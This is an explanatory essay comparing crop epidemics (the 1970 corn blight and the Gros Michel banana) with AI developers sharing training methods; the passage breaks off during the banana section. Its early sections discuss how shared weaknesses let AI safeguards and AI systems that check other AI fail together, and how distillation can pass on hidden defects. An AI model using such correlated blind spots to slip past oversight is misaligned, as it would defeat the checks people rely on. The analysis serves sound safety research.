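# Crop epidemics and genetic uniformity as an analogy for AI developers relying on the same methods

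## What the comparison between crops and AI systems claims

Genetic uniformity in a crop means that the plants carry the same genes, either throughout or for the one trait that matters. Farmers and buyers want it because uniform plants are easier to harvest and sell, but it has also let a single fungus damage a whole industry. *Reconsidering the Lessons Learned from the 1970 Southern Corn Leaf Blight Epidemic* (2024) estimates that the blight destroyed about 16% of the US corn crop in 1970. Seed companies had produced most of that year's hybrid seed with the same inherited cytoplasm (the part of a cell outside the nucleus), known as the Texas cytoplasm, and a new form of the fungus did exceptional damage to plants that carried it. Disease damaged the banana trade more slowly. Until the 1950s exporters relied on the Gros Michel, a clone whose plants were almost genetically identical because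 growers raised each one from a shoot of an earlier plant. A soil fungus spread through the plantations of Central and South America until exporters replaced the Gros Michel with another variety, the Cavendish.

Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) have taken epidemics of this kind as a warning. A small number of companies build the most capable AI systems. They train them on much the same text, by much the same methods, and guard them with similar safeguards, a state of affairs that one can call methodological monoculture. (In farming, a monoculture is a single crop that covers a wide area.) If those common methods have a flaw, systems from rival companies could all go wrong at once. Spelled out, the argument makes five claims:

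1. Many systems share a component.
2. The component has a weakness that nobody knows about.
3. Sooner or later a pathogen, an attacker or an unfamiliar situation will expose the weakness.
4. The systems then fail together.
5. Diversity, in use or in reserve, would reduce the loss at an acceptable cost.

A case can support some of these claims and not others, and a person who accepts the danger may still think the remedy too expensive. The argument also depends on a kind of ignorance, in which people choose a component for one property without knowing that it brings another. Don Duvick, chief corn breeder at the seed company Pioneer Hi-Bred, described an example in a radio report, MPR's *Crop seeds, part 1* (1984). He recalled that breeders used the Texas cytoplasm because it stopped plants from making working pollen, and did not know that it also made the plants susceptible to the blight.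 This is one breeder's memory, recorded fourteen years after the epidemic.

### Uniformity and vulnerability

Plant scientists call what went wrong genetic vulnerability, a more exact term than monoculture. The National Research Council's *Managing Global Genetic Resources* (1993) applies the term to a crop that is "uniformly susceptible to a pest, pathogen, or environment hazard" because of its genes. The Council, which advises the US government on science, said the risk depends on how uniform the plants are in the trait that controls susceptibility and how much land they cover. The risk also rises if the pest or pathogen spreads easily or if the weather helps it multiply.

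Under this definition, a crop can be uniform and safe. Farmers want plants that ripen together, and that kind of uniformity does no harm by itself. Plants can also differ in most of their genes and still be vulnerable because they share one fatal trait. The National Research Council gives the American chestnut as an example. The species was genetically varied, but the fungus that causes chestnut blight nearly wiped it out because the trees varied too little in their ability to resist it.

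The Council called such cases unusual. More often, it found, farmers grow related varieties that all depend on the same gene for resistance, over large areas and season after season. The plants are well defended until a new race of the pathogen appears, a race being a variant defined by which host varieties it can attack. The resistance then "breaks down" because the pathogen has changed, not the plants. Plants can therefore share a weakness either because they all lack a defence, as the chestnuts did, or because they all depend on the same one, as these crop varieties did.

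The Council's distinction, though made about plants, is also useful for AI. The number of companies or products is a poor measure of diversity. Like the chestnut, ten models could differ in many ways, such as size, style and price, but share the one trait that an attacker exploits. Models that run on the same make of chip, on the other hand, may have nothing in common that matters to a given failure. Anyone who says that AI systems are alike has to specify in what respect, and then show that this similarity matters for safety.

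### What AI developers have in common

The components that AI developers might share come from how they build large language models, the systems behind chatbots and most AI agents. In pretraining, the first stage, the developer feeds the model an enormous amount of text, much of it from the web, and adjusts the model's internal numbers until it is good at predicting what comes next. The model can then continue a document, but it does not dependably follow instructions or refuse dangerous ones. Further training, called post-training, shapes how it behaves. In one common post-training method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare answers and mark the better one. The developer trains a second model to predict those judgements, then adjusts the language model so that it more often gives answers the second model scores highly. In distillation, a developer trains one model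 on the outputs of another, which is a cheap way to copy abilities.

Overlap is possible at each stage. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) points out that two companies can use different base models and still share a basic design, large parts of their data (for instance, the public web archive Common Crawl) and human-feedback training. Distillation, which trains one model on another's outputs, links models more directly. The Chinese company DeepSeek distilled its R1 model into Qwen and Llama models, which other companies had built. *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues, 2026) cites this case, as well as volunteers who trained open models from five developers on outputs attributed to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. It warns that distillation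 can pass on traits that aren't visible in the training data. If so, a developer could inspect the data carefully and still inherit a defect from another developer's model.

Cost also encourages developers to use the same methods. Only well-funded organisations can train a leading model, so many AI agents are likely to run on a few similar ones, according to *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025). A failed training run is expensive, so it is safer to use a method that has already worked for a competitor. All this is better evidence that systems share components than that they share a weakness, because developers who start with the same algorithm and much the same web text can produce models that behave differently by using different post-training data.

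### Failure modes and correlated failure

In AI safety, the equivalent of susceptibility is a failure mode, which Dung and Mai (2025) define in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* as a condition under which a safety method has a real chance of not working. They hold that every technique for keeping AI systems from causing harm has failure modes. (Reid and colleagues use the term for the mechanism by which a system fails, and use "risk" for that mechanism together with its likelihood and severity.) Since no technique is certain to work, many researchers favour defence in depth, which means using several protections at once so that some can fail without disaster. Dung and Mai argue that how much safety this adds depends on how correlated the failures are, that is, how much more often they occur together than independent failures would.

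Suppose a developer has three safeguards and each misses one dangerous request in ten. If the misses are independent, all three miss the same request one time in a thousand (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). If all three miss the same requests because they share a failure mode, one dangerous request in ten still gets through, and the second and third safeguards add nothing. In general, *k* independent safeguards that each fail with probability *q* all fail together with probability *q*ᵏ, while *k* copies of one safeguard all fail together with probability *q*.

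*Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) studies the same gap for people who apply to several lenders or employers. An applicant to *k* firms seems to get *k* tries, but gets something closer to one if all the firms' models make the same mistakes. The paper separates two sources of error. Some errors come from chance in the training process, and a second run on the same data may well correct them. Others come from the data. If a group makes up one person in a thousand, the chance that a shared training set of a thousand people contains nobody from the group is (1 − 0.001)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, and every model trained on such a set may misjudge the group's members. Tripling the amount of data lowers the chance to about 5%, but training more models on the original thousand people doesn't change it. As with the chestnut, the models differ from one another, but not in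 the thing that causes the error.

Correlated failure is hard to define because someone has to decide what independent failure would look like. Most models get the hardest questions wrong, so a shared error on a hard question is weak evidence of a common flaw. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) reports that varying such assumptions about independence could make the estimated monoculture virtually disappear. The worry may still be justified, but a high rate of agreement between models is not enough to show that they share a flaw.

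### How the analogy entered computing

The crop comparison came to AI from discussions of computer viruses. By early 2002, people had compared the internet's dependence on one vendor's software to the cotton fields of the American South, where an insect, the boll weevil, ruined a regional economy that depended on cotton. Around the same time, two biologists wrote in a letter to the journal *Emerging Infectious Diseases* that the predominance of a single operating system, Microsoft Windows, made it easier both to share files and to spread infections. ADTmag's *Questioning the Monoculture Argument* (2004) quotes the letter.

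A year later, *CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003), written by seven security specialists, gave the fullest early statement of the comparison. It started from two recent worms, NIMDA and Slammer, which had spread very quickly through Windows machines because nearly every target had the same vulnerabilities. The paper distinguished redundancy from diversification. A backup machine of the same type protects well against a random fault but is useless against an attack that can reach both machines. Protecting against such an attack requires different kinds of machines, just as farmers plant more than one crop so that the next blight doesn't destroy everything. Windows then had 94% of US sales of consumer client software, and the paper proposed that no operating system should have more than half of the installed machines in any critical industry or government. Its publisher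 was a trade association that had long campaigned against Microsoft, which is a reason to read the policy advice with some care, but the reasoning about worms does not depend on who published it.

Slammer also complicates the claim that the shared weakness is unknown. Geer and colleagues report that the flaw and its fix were both six months old when the worm struck. The weakness was public, but many users had not installed the fix. A common component can therefore be dangerous even after its defect is known, if replacing it everywhere takes longer than attacking it.

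*Potatoes, Cotton, and Cyber Insecurity* records that the researchers cited the Irish potato famine and the boll weevil when they presented their work to the press. They credited new strains of cotton with helping to beat the weevil, according to Route Fifty's *Microsoft and cotton* (2003), but southern farmers also turned to corn, soybeans and peanuts. Planting a different crop adds more diversity than planting a new strain of the same one. In AI, the new strain might correspond to a second company's language model, and the different crop to a safeguard that does not use a language model.

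Dave Aucsmith raised the objection about cost almost at once, in *Monoculture*, an exchange with Geer in a security magazine. He argued that organisations standardise to save on buying, running and maintaining their machines, and that every additional platform needs its own versions of custom software. Airlines do not fly as many types of aircraft as they can just to prevent one design defect from grounding the whole fleet. Aucsmith was disputing only the last of the five claims, and his objection has force, because diversity can reduce one kind of loss without being worth the cost.

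Nearly two decades later, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) extended the argument from software to decisions in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*. They called the farming comparison a mainstay of writing on computer security, and showed that uniformity can do harm even without anything like a blight. In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own recruiter or buy a ranking from a common vendor, whose algorithm is more accurate. The firms choose in random order, and each hires the highest-ranked candidate still available. If both buy the algorithm's ranking, they have the same list with the same mistakes, and the second firm hires the next candidate on that list. If that firm had used its own recruiter, it would have had a fresh judgement of the remaining candidates.

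The theorem has two conditions. First, when two independent rankings disagree about the best candidate, a ranking's first choice must on average be better than its second. Second, the firm that chooses second must do better when its rival's ranking is less accurate. If both hold, then for any level of recruiter skill there is a more accurate algorithm that each firm will prefer to its recruiters whatever the other firm does, even though the two hires together would be better if both firms had kept their recruiters. This loss occurs in ordinary use, without a hidden flaw or an attack, so the result supports diversity for reasons that depend little on the comparison with the corn blight.

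Raghavan has since urged caution. Hedden and Raghavan (2026) write in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* that "a quick analogy with agriculture" is not enough to show that algorithmic monoculture is bad, and they find that the common objections to it either fail or are not decisive. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026), a mathematical study of hiring markets, puts a limit on how much total welfare such a market can lose and finds no grave risk there. Both works are about many separate decisions, such as who gets a job or a loan, where one person's rejection can be another's opportunity. There is no such offsetting gain when a safeguard fails in every AI system at once, so their reassuring conclusions apply only partly to AI safety.

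*Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) widened the definition of monoculture to include systems that share only components, such as datasets or models. AI safety writers need this broader sense, and they began using the word in 2025 and 2026. Reid and colleagues illustrate "monoculture collapse" with a hypothetical case in which five fraud-detection agents, all variants of one base model, miss the same new scheme, and their agreement looks like confidence. Gradient Institute's *Scaling sameness* applies the idea to AI systems that check other AI systems, and compares them to slices of cheese whose holes line up.

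These writers mostly leave out the crops. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues open with a sentence on genetic diversity and viruses, then go straight to software. Mentions of a harvest or plantation are brief and usually come in discussions of something other than safety. Hassani (2026) writes in *Artificial Intelligence as Monism* that "a monoculture of method is as fragile as a monoculture of crop", but the passage is about innovation. The newsletter essay *The AI Monoculture Problem* uses the Gros Michel banana to raise the question of whether a successor will be ready if the transformer, the design behind nearly all language models, reaches its limits. *Culture in the Code* (2026) uses German single-species forestry to discuss the loss of different traditions of knowledge.

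The full five-claim argument is therefore a reconstruction from authors who each defend part of it. Dung and Mai argue that correlated failures undermine defence in depth. The National Research Council argued that crops are at risk when they are alike in the trait under attack. A further inference is that the history of seed and planting policy can help a developer or a government choose among AI safety methods. This inference holds only if the corn and banana cases fit the five claims in detail.

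## The 1970 southern corn leaf blight

Corn fits the first of the five claims closely, because seed companies deliberately bred one component into most of the crop to save labour. A corn plant's male part, the tassel, sheds pollen from the top of the plant, and its female parts, the ears, receive pollen lower down and form the grain. To produce hybrid seed, a grower plants two inbred lines side by side and lets one pollinate the other. The plants within each line are nearly identical after generations of self-pollination. The line that bears the seed must not pollinate itself, so workers pulled off its tassels by hand. By the end of the 1930s, farmers in the Corn Belt, the main corn-growing region of the Midwest, planted only hybrids, according to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Texas male-sterile cytoplasm Corn* (2025). Detasseling had become a large and expensive seasonal job.

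The alternative came from a chance find. *Cytoplasmic sterility in corn* records that in the mid-1930s P. C. Mangelsdorf, of the Texas Agricultural Experiment Station, noticed plants without working pollen in a variety named Mexican June and in two varieties derived from it. The cause later proved to be in the cytoplasm, which a corn plant inherits only from its seed parent. In these plants, a layer of cells that feeds the developing pollen breaks down too early, according to *The Genetics, Pathology, and Molecular Biology of T-Cytoplasm Male Sterility in Maize* (1999). A seed parent with this cytoplasm needs no detasseling. Breeders knew of other cytoplasms with the same effect, but the Texas type became popular because its sterility held up in hot weather, as Shike explains in *When the Corn Died*.

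Sterile plants would have been useless to farmers, since corn forms no grain without pollen. Breeders solved this with restorer genes, which sit in the nucleus and can come from the pollen parent. Two of them, *Rf1* and *Rf2a*, together make plants with Texas cytoplasm fertile again. *What Does the Molecular Genetics of Different Types of Restorer-of-Fertility Genes Imply?* reports that *Rf2a* helps restore fertility without altering the protein associated with the sterility. The restored crop still carried the Texas cytoplasm, but it shed pollen normally, and sterility was the only effect of the cytoplasm that a farmer would have noticed.

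### How different hybrids came to share a cytoplasm

A breeder could move almost any inbred line into Texas cytoplasm by repeated crossing. The breeder first pollinates a Texas-cytoplasm plant with the chosen line. The offspring get their cytoplasm from that plant and half of their nuclear genes from the chosen line. The breeder then pollinates the offspring with the chosen line and repeats this in each generation. Each cross halves the original plant's remaining share of the nuclear genes, so six more crosses after the first leave less than 1%. The resulting plants are nearly identical to the chosen line except for their cytoplasm. Companies could convert one line after another this way.

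The hybrids in farmers' fields therefore shared a cytoplasm but differed in their nuclear genes. Those differences were limited, since six inbred lines went into the hybrids on at least 71% of US corn land in 1969, according to the National Research Council. But the shared cytoplasm, not the limited nuclear diversity, made the crop vulnerable, because the same lines resisted the new form of the disease when they had normal cytoplasm.

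Estimates of how much of the 1970 crop had Texas cytoplasm mostly fall between 80% and 90%. Bauer (1972), in *The Corn Blight Problem*, puts it at 85 to 90%, and Bruns (2017), in *Southern Corn Leaf Blight*, at over 85% of hybrids. Doyle (2001), in *Corn Disease Panics Stock Market, U.S. President*, a reprint of a chapter from a 1985 book, gives at least 80%. Doyle also quotes a contemporary figure of 46 million acres, which would be nearer 70% of the roughly 66 million acres of US corn in 1969. Farmers could still choose among many different hybrids, but even by the lowest estimate, most of the crop had the same cytoplasm. Popular accounts sometimes mistake this shared cytoplasm for a single variety. Sidik (2023), in *The Next Pandemic Could Strike Crops, Not People*, contrasts a single strain behind up to 90% of the country's corn with the thousands of varieties that farmers had grown before.

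### One gene with two effects

The weakness lies in the mitochondria, the bodies in the cytoplasm that supply the cell with usable energy. Mitochondria have a small set of their own genes, which in Texas cytoplasm includes T-*urf13*, a gene that other corn lacks. It arose when pieces of two ordinary mitochondrial genes joined together. About 88% of its sequence comes from a stretch of DNA that does not normally code for any protein (Arun, Kuriakose and colleagues, 2011, *Transformation and analysis of tobacco plant var Petit havana with T-urf13 gene*). By accident, the combined sequence codes for a small protein named URF13, which sits in the mitochondrion's inner membrane.

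A mitochondrion makes the cell's fuel by pumping hydrogen ions across that membrane and using their flow back, which works only if the membrane does not leak. With URF13 in it, the membrane still works well enough for the plant to grow and yield normally. But the fungus releases a compound called T-toxin, which binds to URF13. The protein then forms pores, and ions leak out along with NAD⁺, a molecule the cell needs for respiration, according to *Molecular Interactions of Bipolaris maydis T-Toxin and Maize*. The membrane loses its electrical charge and the cell dies, as *3-Hydroxypropanoic acid contributing to pollen abortion in ogura cytoplasmic male sterility* summarises the process. The fungus benefits because it feeds on dead tissue.

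Only one form of the fungus, race T, makes the toxin. The older form, race O, had been a minor nuisance in the United States for decades. Race O normally attacks only the leaves, whereas race T also attacks stalks, husks, ears and cobs, according to the Crop Protection Network's *Southern Corn Leaf Blight of Corn* (2019). *T-Toxin Virulence Genes* (Haridas, González and colleagues, 2023) reports that race T carries about a million letters of DNA that race O lacks, with the ten known genes for making the toxin scattered among them. This is a much larger change than accounts from the time suggest when they describe race T as a mutation. The arrangement is the same in strains from widely separated places, so race T probably arose once, when DNA from another source entered a race O strain. The source of the DNA and the date it entered are still unknown.

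Several lines of evidence point to URF13 as the target. Yeast and bacteria given its gene become sensitive to methomyl, an insecticide that harms Texas-cytoplasm corn the same way the toxin does, despite having a quite different structure. A second fungus, *Phyllosticta maydis*, makes its own toxin against the same plants, so this one protein made the crop vulnerable to two fungi and an insecticide.

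How URF13 stops pollen is less clear. Arun and colleagues put the gene into tobacco, with a control sequence that switched it on only in the tissue that feeds the pollen. They expected many sterile plants but got one. In earlier experiments the gene was switched on throughout the tobacco plant, and many of those plants were sensitive to methomyl, but only about 3 to 5% were sterile. In tobacco, at least, the sensitivity transfers more easily than the useful trait, sterility. In corn the two traits came together, and the National Research Council cites the epidemic as a case of pleiotropy, in which one gene affects several characteristics. Breeders could not have seen the corn's susceptibility in a field without race T. Texas cytoplasm made corn vulnerable by adding a target that ordinary corn does not have, unlike the chestnuts, which were vulnerable because they lacked a defence.

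### The warnings before 1970

Two plant breeders in the Philippines were the first to report that southern corn leaf blight was heavily damaging some of their hybrids, whose parent lines came from the United States and had Texas cytoplasm. Bruns dates the discovery to 1961. Doyle dates the published reports to 1962 and 1965 and says the breeders had seen the damage as early as 1957.

American researchers followed up on the failures in the Philippines. Duvick, the Pioneer Hi-Bred breeder, wrote in 1965 that he knew of no difference between normal and Texas cytoplasm in the United States. He thought that Texas cytoplasm might slightly weaken the plants and that Philippine conditions made this worse. In 1963, Art Hooker, a plant pathologist at the University of Illinois, and his colleagues had exposed the inbred lines that failed in the Philippines to the fungus, using both normal and Texas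 cytoplasm. They found no difference and did not publish the result. Doyle explains that they had not used race T. URF13 does not harm the plant without race T's toxin, so their test could not have revealed the weakness however many plants they had grown.

The next warning came from a different disease. In the autumn of 1967 Gayle Worf, a plant pathologist in Wisconsin, traced odd symptoms on a seed producer's corn to a *Phyllosticta* fungus. The disease, which Worf and his colleagues named yellow leaf blight, spread during the cool, wet spring that followed. In the seed fields it badly blighted the female rows, which had Texas cytoplasm, but did little damage to the male rows beside them. Worf and a colleague, Deane Arny, then planted pairs of inbreds that differed only in their cytoplasm. The inbreds with Texas cytoplasm were susceptible and the others were resistant.

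This was the comparison Hooker had attempted, but with a fungus that could show the difference. Worf presented the findings to seed producers in the autumn of 1968 and suggested that they go back to normal cytoplasm, but only for seed meant for vulnerable sites. The chief distributor of inbred seed to the trade stood up and asked whether the "young man" knew what he was saying. Worf wrote this account from memory in 2020 for the University of Wisconsin–Madison, so he may have embellished the details of the quarrel.

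At least one company, the Illinois seed firm Funk Brothers, switched its production back to an older kind of hybrid after noticing in 1968 that the popular hybrids were becoming more vulnerable to insects and to some milder strains of blight. Doyle does not know what prompted the firm to look.

By 1969 race T had appeared in scattered fields in Illinois, Indiana and Iowa. Hooker had isolated the new race by September, but the seed for 1970 was already in storage. Plant pathologists were already uneasy about the way the Midwest grew its crops. A symposium volume from that December, *Disease Consequences of Intensive and Extensive Culture of Field Crops* (Browning, 1969), covered possible disease threats in the Corn Belt. In the spring of 1970 Hooker wrote that although US hybrids varied genetically, their cytoplasm was essentially uniform, and that most of the crop was now susceptible to a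 pathogen capable of causing an epidemic. Shike calls the statement prophetic, but it was not published until August, when the epidemic had reached the Corn Belt.

### The summer of 1970

The first report of the blight that year came from southern Florida in February. By the second half of May, heavy infestations had appeared in southern Alabama and Mississippi, and by the middle of June the disease covered Florida and most of Mississippi. Corn Belt farmers had planted by then. Moist winds carried the spores north into Kentucky, Tennessee and Missouri, then into Illinois, Indiana, Ohio and eastern Iowa, and by late August the blight had reached Minnesota, Michigan and Ontario. The fungus could produce a new generation about every ten days, and in some fields it destroyed all the corn in that time.

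Bauer, who worked at Purdue University in Indiana, attributed the epidemic to the combination of a susceptible host, a virulent pathogen and warm, damp weather. He argued that the disease would not have spread so widely if any of the three had been missing. Drought limited it in the western Corn Belt, where farmers had also planted susceptible corn.

Official forecasts were slow to reflect the spread of the blight. On 1 August the US Department of Agriculture still expected a record harvest, and a week later it began to lower its estimate. On 17 August, after newspapers reported blight in Iowa, traders at the Chicago Board of Trade exchanged 193 million bushels of corn, more than on any previous day. Phil Specht, who farmed 900 acres in eastern Iowa, told MPR that a neighbour came over one Sunday that month to tell him the corn was dying, and the two of them drove round the whole township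 looking at it.

Terry Williams, a new research scientist at Pioneer, gave his father enough seed to plant 15 acres in Indiana with a new hybrid that the company had not yet put into Texas cytoplasm. Williams told Shike that the field stood out so clearly that farmers drove from all around to ask what his father had done differently.

### How much corn the blight destroyed

The usual estimate of the loss, about 15%, comes from comparing the harvest with the July forecast. Bauer reports a shortfall of about 700 million bushels against an expected 4.8 billion, which is 14.6%. Yield per acre fell from a forecast 83.1 bushels to 71.7, a drop he also gives as 15%, though it is just under 14%. *Reconsidering the Lessons Learned* (2024) estimates the loss at 16% and values it at about $8 billion in today's money; people at the time spoke of $1 billion.

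Other estimates are much higher. Shike gives 25%, and *Genetic basis of resistance to southern corn leaf blight* gives 20 to 30%, citing a 1972 review by the plant pathologist A. J. Ullstrup that other writers cite for 15%. Doyle gives the loss as both 15% and more than 1.02 billion bushels, which are inconsistent. If the harvest was about 4.1 billion bushels, as Bauer's numbers imply, a loss of 1.02 billion would be 20% of a healthy crop of 5.1 billion.

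Part of the disagreement may come from what each figure counts. The shortfall against the forecast includes drought damage, so it may overstate the effect of the blight. It may also understate it, because good weather gave the northern states above-normal yields that offset some of the losses further south. An estimate of disease damage alone could therefore be higher than 15%, but none of the sources that give a higher number shows how it was calculated. Fifteen percent is the safest figure for the overall shortfall, but it is less certain as an estimate of what the fungus destroyed.

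US corn yields leave room to doubt that the epidemic was a disaster. *Blight is right* (2012), a post on an agricultural biodiversity blog, responded to a challenge from a reader who had once shown an audience about 70 years of these yields with the dates removed. Nobody could pick out the blight year. With the long upward trend removed, 1970 shows as a dip, but the drought of 1988 and the floods of 1993 did more damage. The blogger replied that 1970 had no bad weather to explain its dip. This overlooks the drought in the west, but Darrel Good, a specialist in corn yields at the University of Illinois, was also fairly sure that the blight was the main cause.

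National averages also don't show where the losses occurred. *Mapping the 1970 corn blight* (2012), a contribution to the same discussion, compares each county's actual yield in 1970 with the yield expected from a straight line fitted to its 1950–1969 yields. Counties in the southeast fell far below their expected yields, while those in the north and west were mostly near or above theirs. Some southern states lost more than half their corn.

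Consumers hardly noticed, because the country had grain in reserve and could feed livestock on other crops. Doyle quotes the biologist H. Garrison Wilkes, who pointed out that the same failure would have been disastrous in Guatemala or Kenya, where people got half their calories from corn. The harm from a shared failure depends on reserves as well as on the size of the failure.

### Why the epidemic lasted one year

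The remedy was clear once the cause was known, because normal cytoplasm still existed and plants that had it resisted race T. It still existed partly because a line with Texas cytoplasm makes no pollen and cannot reproduce itself, so breeders had to keep a fertile version to pollinate it. Seed companies therefore already had many inbreds in normal cytoplasm. They could go back to these without breeding new ones, provided that they paid people to pull tassels again.

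Replacing the seed took time, because a company needs a growing season to multiply it. US firms grew extra seed over the winter in Mexico, Hawaii and Argentina, but by the spring of 1971 there was new seed for only about 23% of the crop, according to Doyle. Shike says that resistant and partly resistant seed together could plant about half of it. The figures probably differ mostly because Shike's includes partly resistant seed, since companies also sold blends of resistant and susceptible seed. One farmer who had bought a supposed half-and-half blend complained that he could not find the half without blight. A black market developed, and thieves hijacked a truckload of resistant seed. Companies released some new hybrids to farmers without their usual long testing.

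The distribution of the seed also mattered. The hard-hit states of Illinois, Indiana and Missouri, along with eastern Iowa, planted relatively more resistant seed, while companies sold susceptible seed in northern and western areas that had escaped the worst of 1970. Seed companies sent much of the new seed south, hoping to buffer against the disease's spread north.

Government agencies and universities set up the Corn Blight Watch Experiment to track the disease, combining field observations every two weeks with aircraft images. Blight was present in 581 counties by July. In the last week of August, about 55% of the Corn Belt acreage had slight or mild infection, but less than 20% had moderate or severe infection, including about 5% with severe infection. Farmers harvested the highest yields on record.

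Resistant seed explains only part of this. Bauer judged weather the most important single factor. A warm, dry spring let farmers plant ten days to two weeks early, so much of the crop was nearly mature before the disease became serious. Cool, dry weather from mid-July to mid-August held the fungus back and helped the ears to fill. Race T had survived the winter in the Corn Belt and appeared earlier than in 1970, and a large part of the crop was still susceptible, so a hot, wet July might have made the second year bad as well.

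By 1972 there was enough resistant seed for everyone, and the epidemic was over. Detasseling resumed, bringing back the summer jobs for teenagers that Texas cytoplasm had nearly eliminated. South Africa withdrew Texas cytoplasm from its breeding programmes only after an outbreak there in 1974, according to *Recent advances in the population biology and management*.

The quick recovery thus depended on both preparation and luck. Seed companies had an older method that worked and plants to use it on, but they needed about two years to supply the whole country. Mild weather protected much of the crop in the meantime.

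### Negligence or bad luck

For half a century, most accounts have treated the epidemic as a blunder by breeders who ignored the danger of uniformity. In its official account in 1972, the National Academy of Sciences traced the epidemic to a quirk in the technology that had made corn plants as alike as identical twins. Iowa farmers sued about sixty seed companies, alleging that officials had known the corn was susceptible before 1969 and perhaps as early as 1962. The Iowa Supreme Court dismissed the case as an improper class action, and some of the farmers who then sued individually received settlements for their court costs.

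Peter Balint-Kurti of the US Department of Agriculture and Jerald Pataky of the University of Illinois dispute the usual verdict on the epidemic in *Reconsidering the Lessons Learned from the 1970 Southern Corn Leaf Blight Epidemic*. They call it a "particularly unfortunate, unusual, and unlucky consequence" of an advance meant to make seed production more efficient, and they describe its resolution as a success for publicly funded research. Readers have reason to be slightly wary of the claim about public research, because the researchers' employers were among the institutions that dealt with the crisis. There is good support for the view that the epidemic was unlucky. Hooker observed in 1971 that nuclear genes determined disease resistance in almost every known case, so breeders had little reason to suspect the cytoplasm. The claim that everyone ignored the Philippine reports is also wrong,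 since Duvick and Hooker both looked into them.

There is some case for calling this negligence. The Academy's report discounted the Philippine warnings partly because the people who gave them had not predicted an epidemic, and Hooker, whose own test had missed the problem, helped write the report. Worf's paired trial showed in 1968 that the cytoplasm could decide whether a plant caught a disease, and the trade's chief supplier of inbred lines rebuffed him. Bad luck can explain when race T appeared, but four-fifths or more of the crop was exposed to it because many companies made the same sensible choice and nobody was responsible for the total. Still, breeders could not have varied every part of the plant, and other crops have shared a cytoplasm without disaster. "Negligence" seems too harsh a word for what was done before 1968, but it is easier to defend after Worf's trial, at least for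 the people who heard the results.

The warnings could have justified different responses at different times. In the early 1960s, they justified a better experiment. Hooker had tested the right plants, but against the wrong fungus. A trial in the Philippines, with American lines in both cytoplasms growing side by side, would have exposed them to whatever was causing the damage there. If it was race T, a few plots would probably have been enough to show the difference. In 1968, the evidence supported Worf's proposal to use normal cytoplasm at the riskiest sites, and perhaps a larger reserve of normal seed. It did not support abandoning Texas cytoplasm everywhere, because the known disease was different and more local.

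Hooker had race T in his laboratory by the autumn of 1969, so companies could have started their winter seed production a year earlier. To estimate roughly what this might have been worth, suppose that 85% of the crop had Texas cytoplasm and that one winter's seed production could have replaced 23 percentage points of it, as it did a year later. The susceptible area would have shrunk by about 27%. If losses had shrunk in proportion, farmers would have saved about $270 million of the $1 billion they lost, and more if the resistant fields had slowed the spread. If the chance of an epidemic was one in ten, producing the seed early would have been worth up to $27 million in advance. But the seed companies would have borne the initial cost, while most of the benefit would have gone to farmers, who could not tell from a bag of seed which cytoplasm they were buying.

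## The Gros Michel banana and its replacement

Banana exporters openly depended on one clone, the Gros Michel, whereas corn breeders did not know about the weakness in the Texas cytoplasm. The exporters chose the Gros Michel deliberately, knew by about 1910 that a fungus was killing it, and kept planting it for roughly another fifty years.

### Why export bananas are clones

Most edible bananas descend from two wild species whose fruit contains seeds. Ordonez, Seidl and colleagues explain in *Worse Comes to Worst* (2015) that farmers selected seedless plants from them over thousands of years. These plants fruit without pollination. Many of them, including the Gros Michel and the Cavendish, also have three sets of chromosomes instead of two. An odd number of sets can't divide evenly, so the plants make very little working pollen and very few seeds. Growers therefore multiply them by planting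 suckers, the shoots that grow from the underground stem.

The sterility that makes a banana pleasant to eat also makes it very hard to breed. The historian John Soluri (2008) reports in *Consumo de massas, biodiversidade e fitomelhoramento da banana de exportação* that breeders at a British agricultural college in Trinidad pollinated about 20,000 flowers in the 1920s and got fewer than 200 seeds. Fifty of the seeds were empty, only 17 germinated, and five plants survived long enough to bear fruit.

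Sterility makes the plants of one variety alike. Hundreds of varieties existed, but the whole trade relied on the Gros Michel because it travelled well. A French botanist took it from Martinique to Jamaica around 1830, and it spread from there to Central America. Its bunches were large and compact and its fruit had thick skin, so shippers could load whole bunches without boxes. It ripened to a deep yellow, and Americans liked the taste. They had eaten few other varieties, so the Gros Michel became their idea of a good banana.

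Buyers then wrote this preference into contracts. *Altered Landscapes and Transformed Livelihoods* (Soluri, 2005) describes a contract that the Tela Railroad Company, a Honduran subsidiary of the United Fruit Company, offered to local growers, under which it would buy only Gros Michel fruit. A grower with a different banana had no other way to ship it. United Fruit, formed in 1899 by the merger of about a dozen firms, owned 650,000 hectares by 1926. It grew bananas on 70,000 of them, virtually all Gros Michel.

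The company spread its plantations over several countries so that a storm, flood or strike in one would not stop the supply. This was sensible, but it offered little protection against a disease that could reach every plantation. Geer and colleagues warned about the same weakness in identical backup computers.

### How the fungus kills a plant and spreads

Race 1 of the fungus *Fusarium oxysporum* f. sp. *cubense* caused the Gros Michel epidemics of Fusarium wilt, also called Panama disease. *The Epidemiology of Fusarium Wilt of Banana* (Pegg, Coates and colleagues, 2019) describes how the infection proceeds. Spores lie dormant in the soil until substances leaking from a nearby root make them germinate. The fungus enters through the small side roots and grows into the xylem, the vessels that carry water up the plant. Most infections end in the root, and by one estimate only about one in twenty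 reaches the underground stem. But a plant has many roots, and once the fungus is in mature vessels, the rising sap carries its spores upward, sometimes 30 centimetres in two or three days.

The plant defends itself by plugging the infected vessels with gels and with outgrowths from neighbouring cells. Resistant bananas do this while the fungus is still in the roots. Susceptible ones do it after the fungus has spread through the plant, and the blockages then help to cut off the plant's water supply. The oldest leaves turn yellow and wilt first, then the younger ones, and finally the plant collapses. The Gros Michel's weakness was a slower version of a defence that other bananas also have, whereas Texas-cytoplasm corn had an extra target for a toxin.

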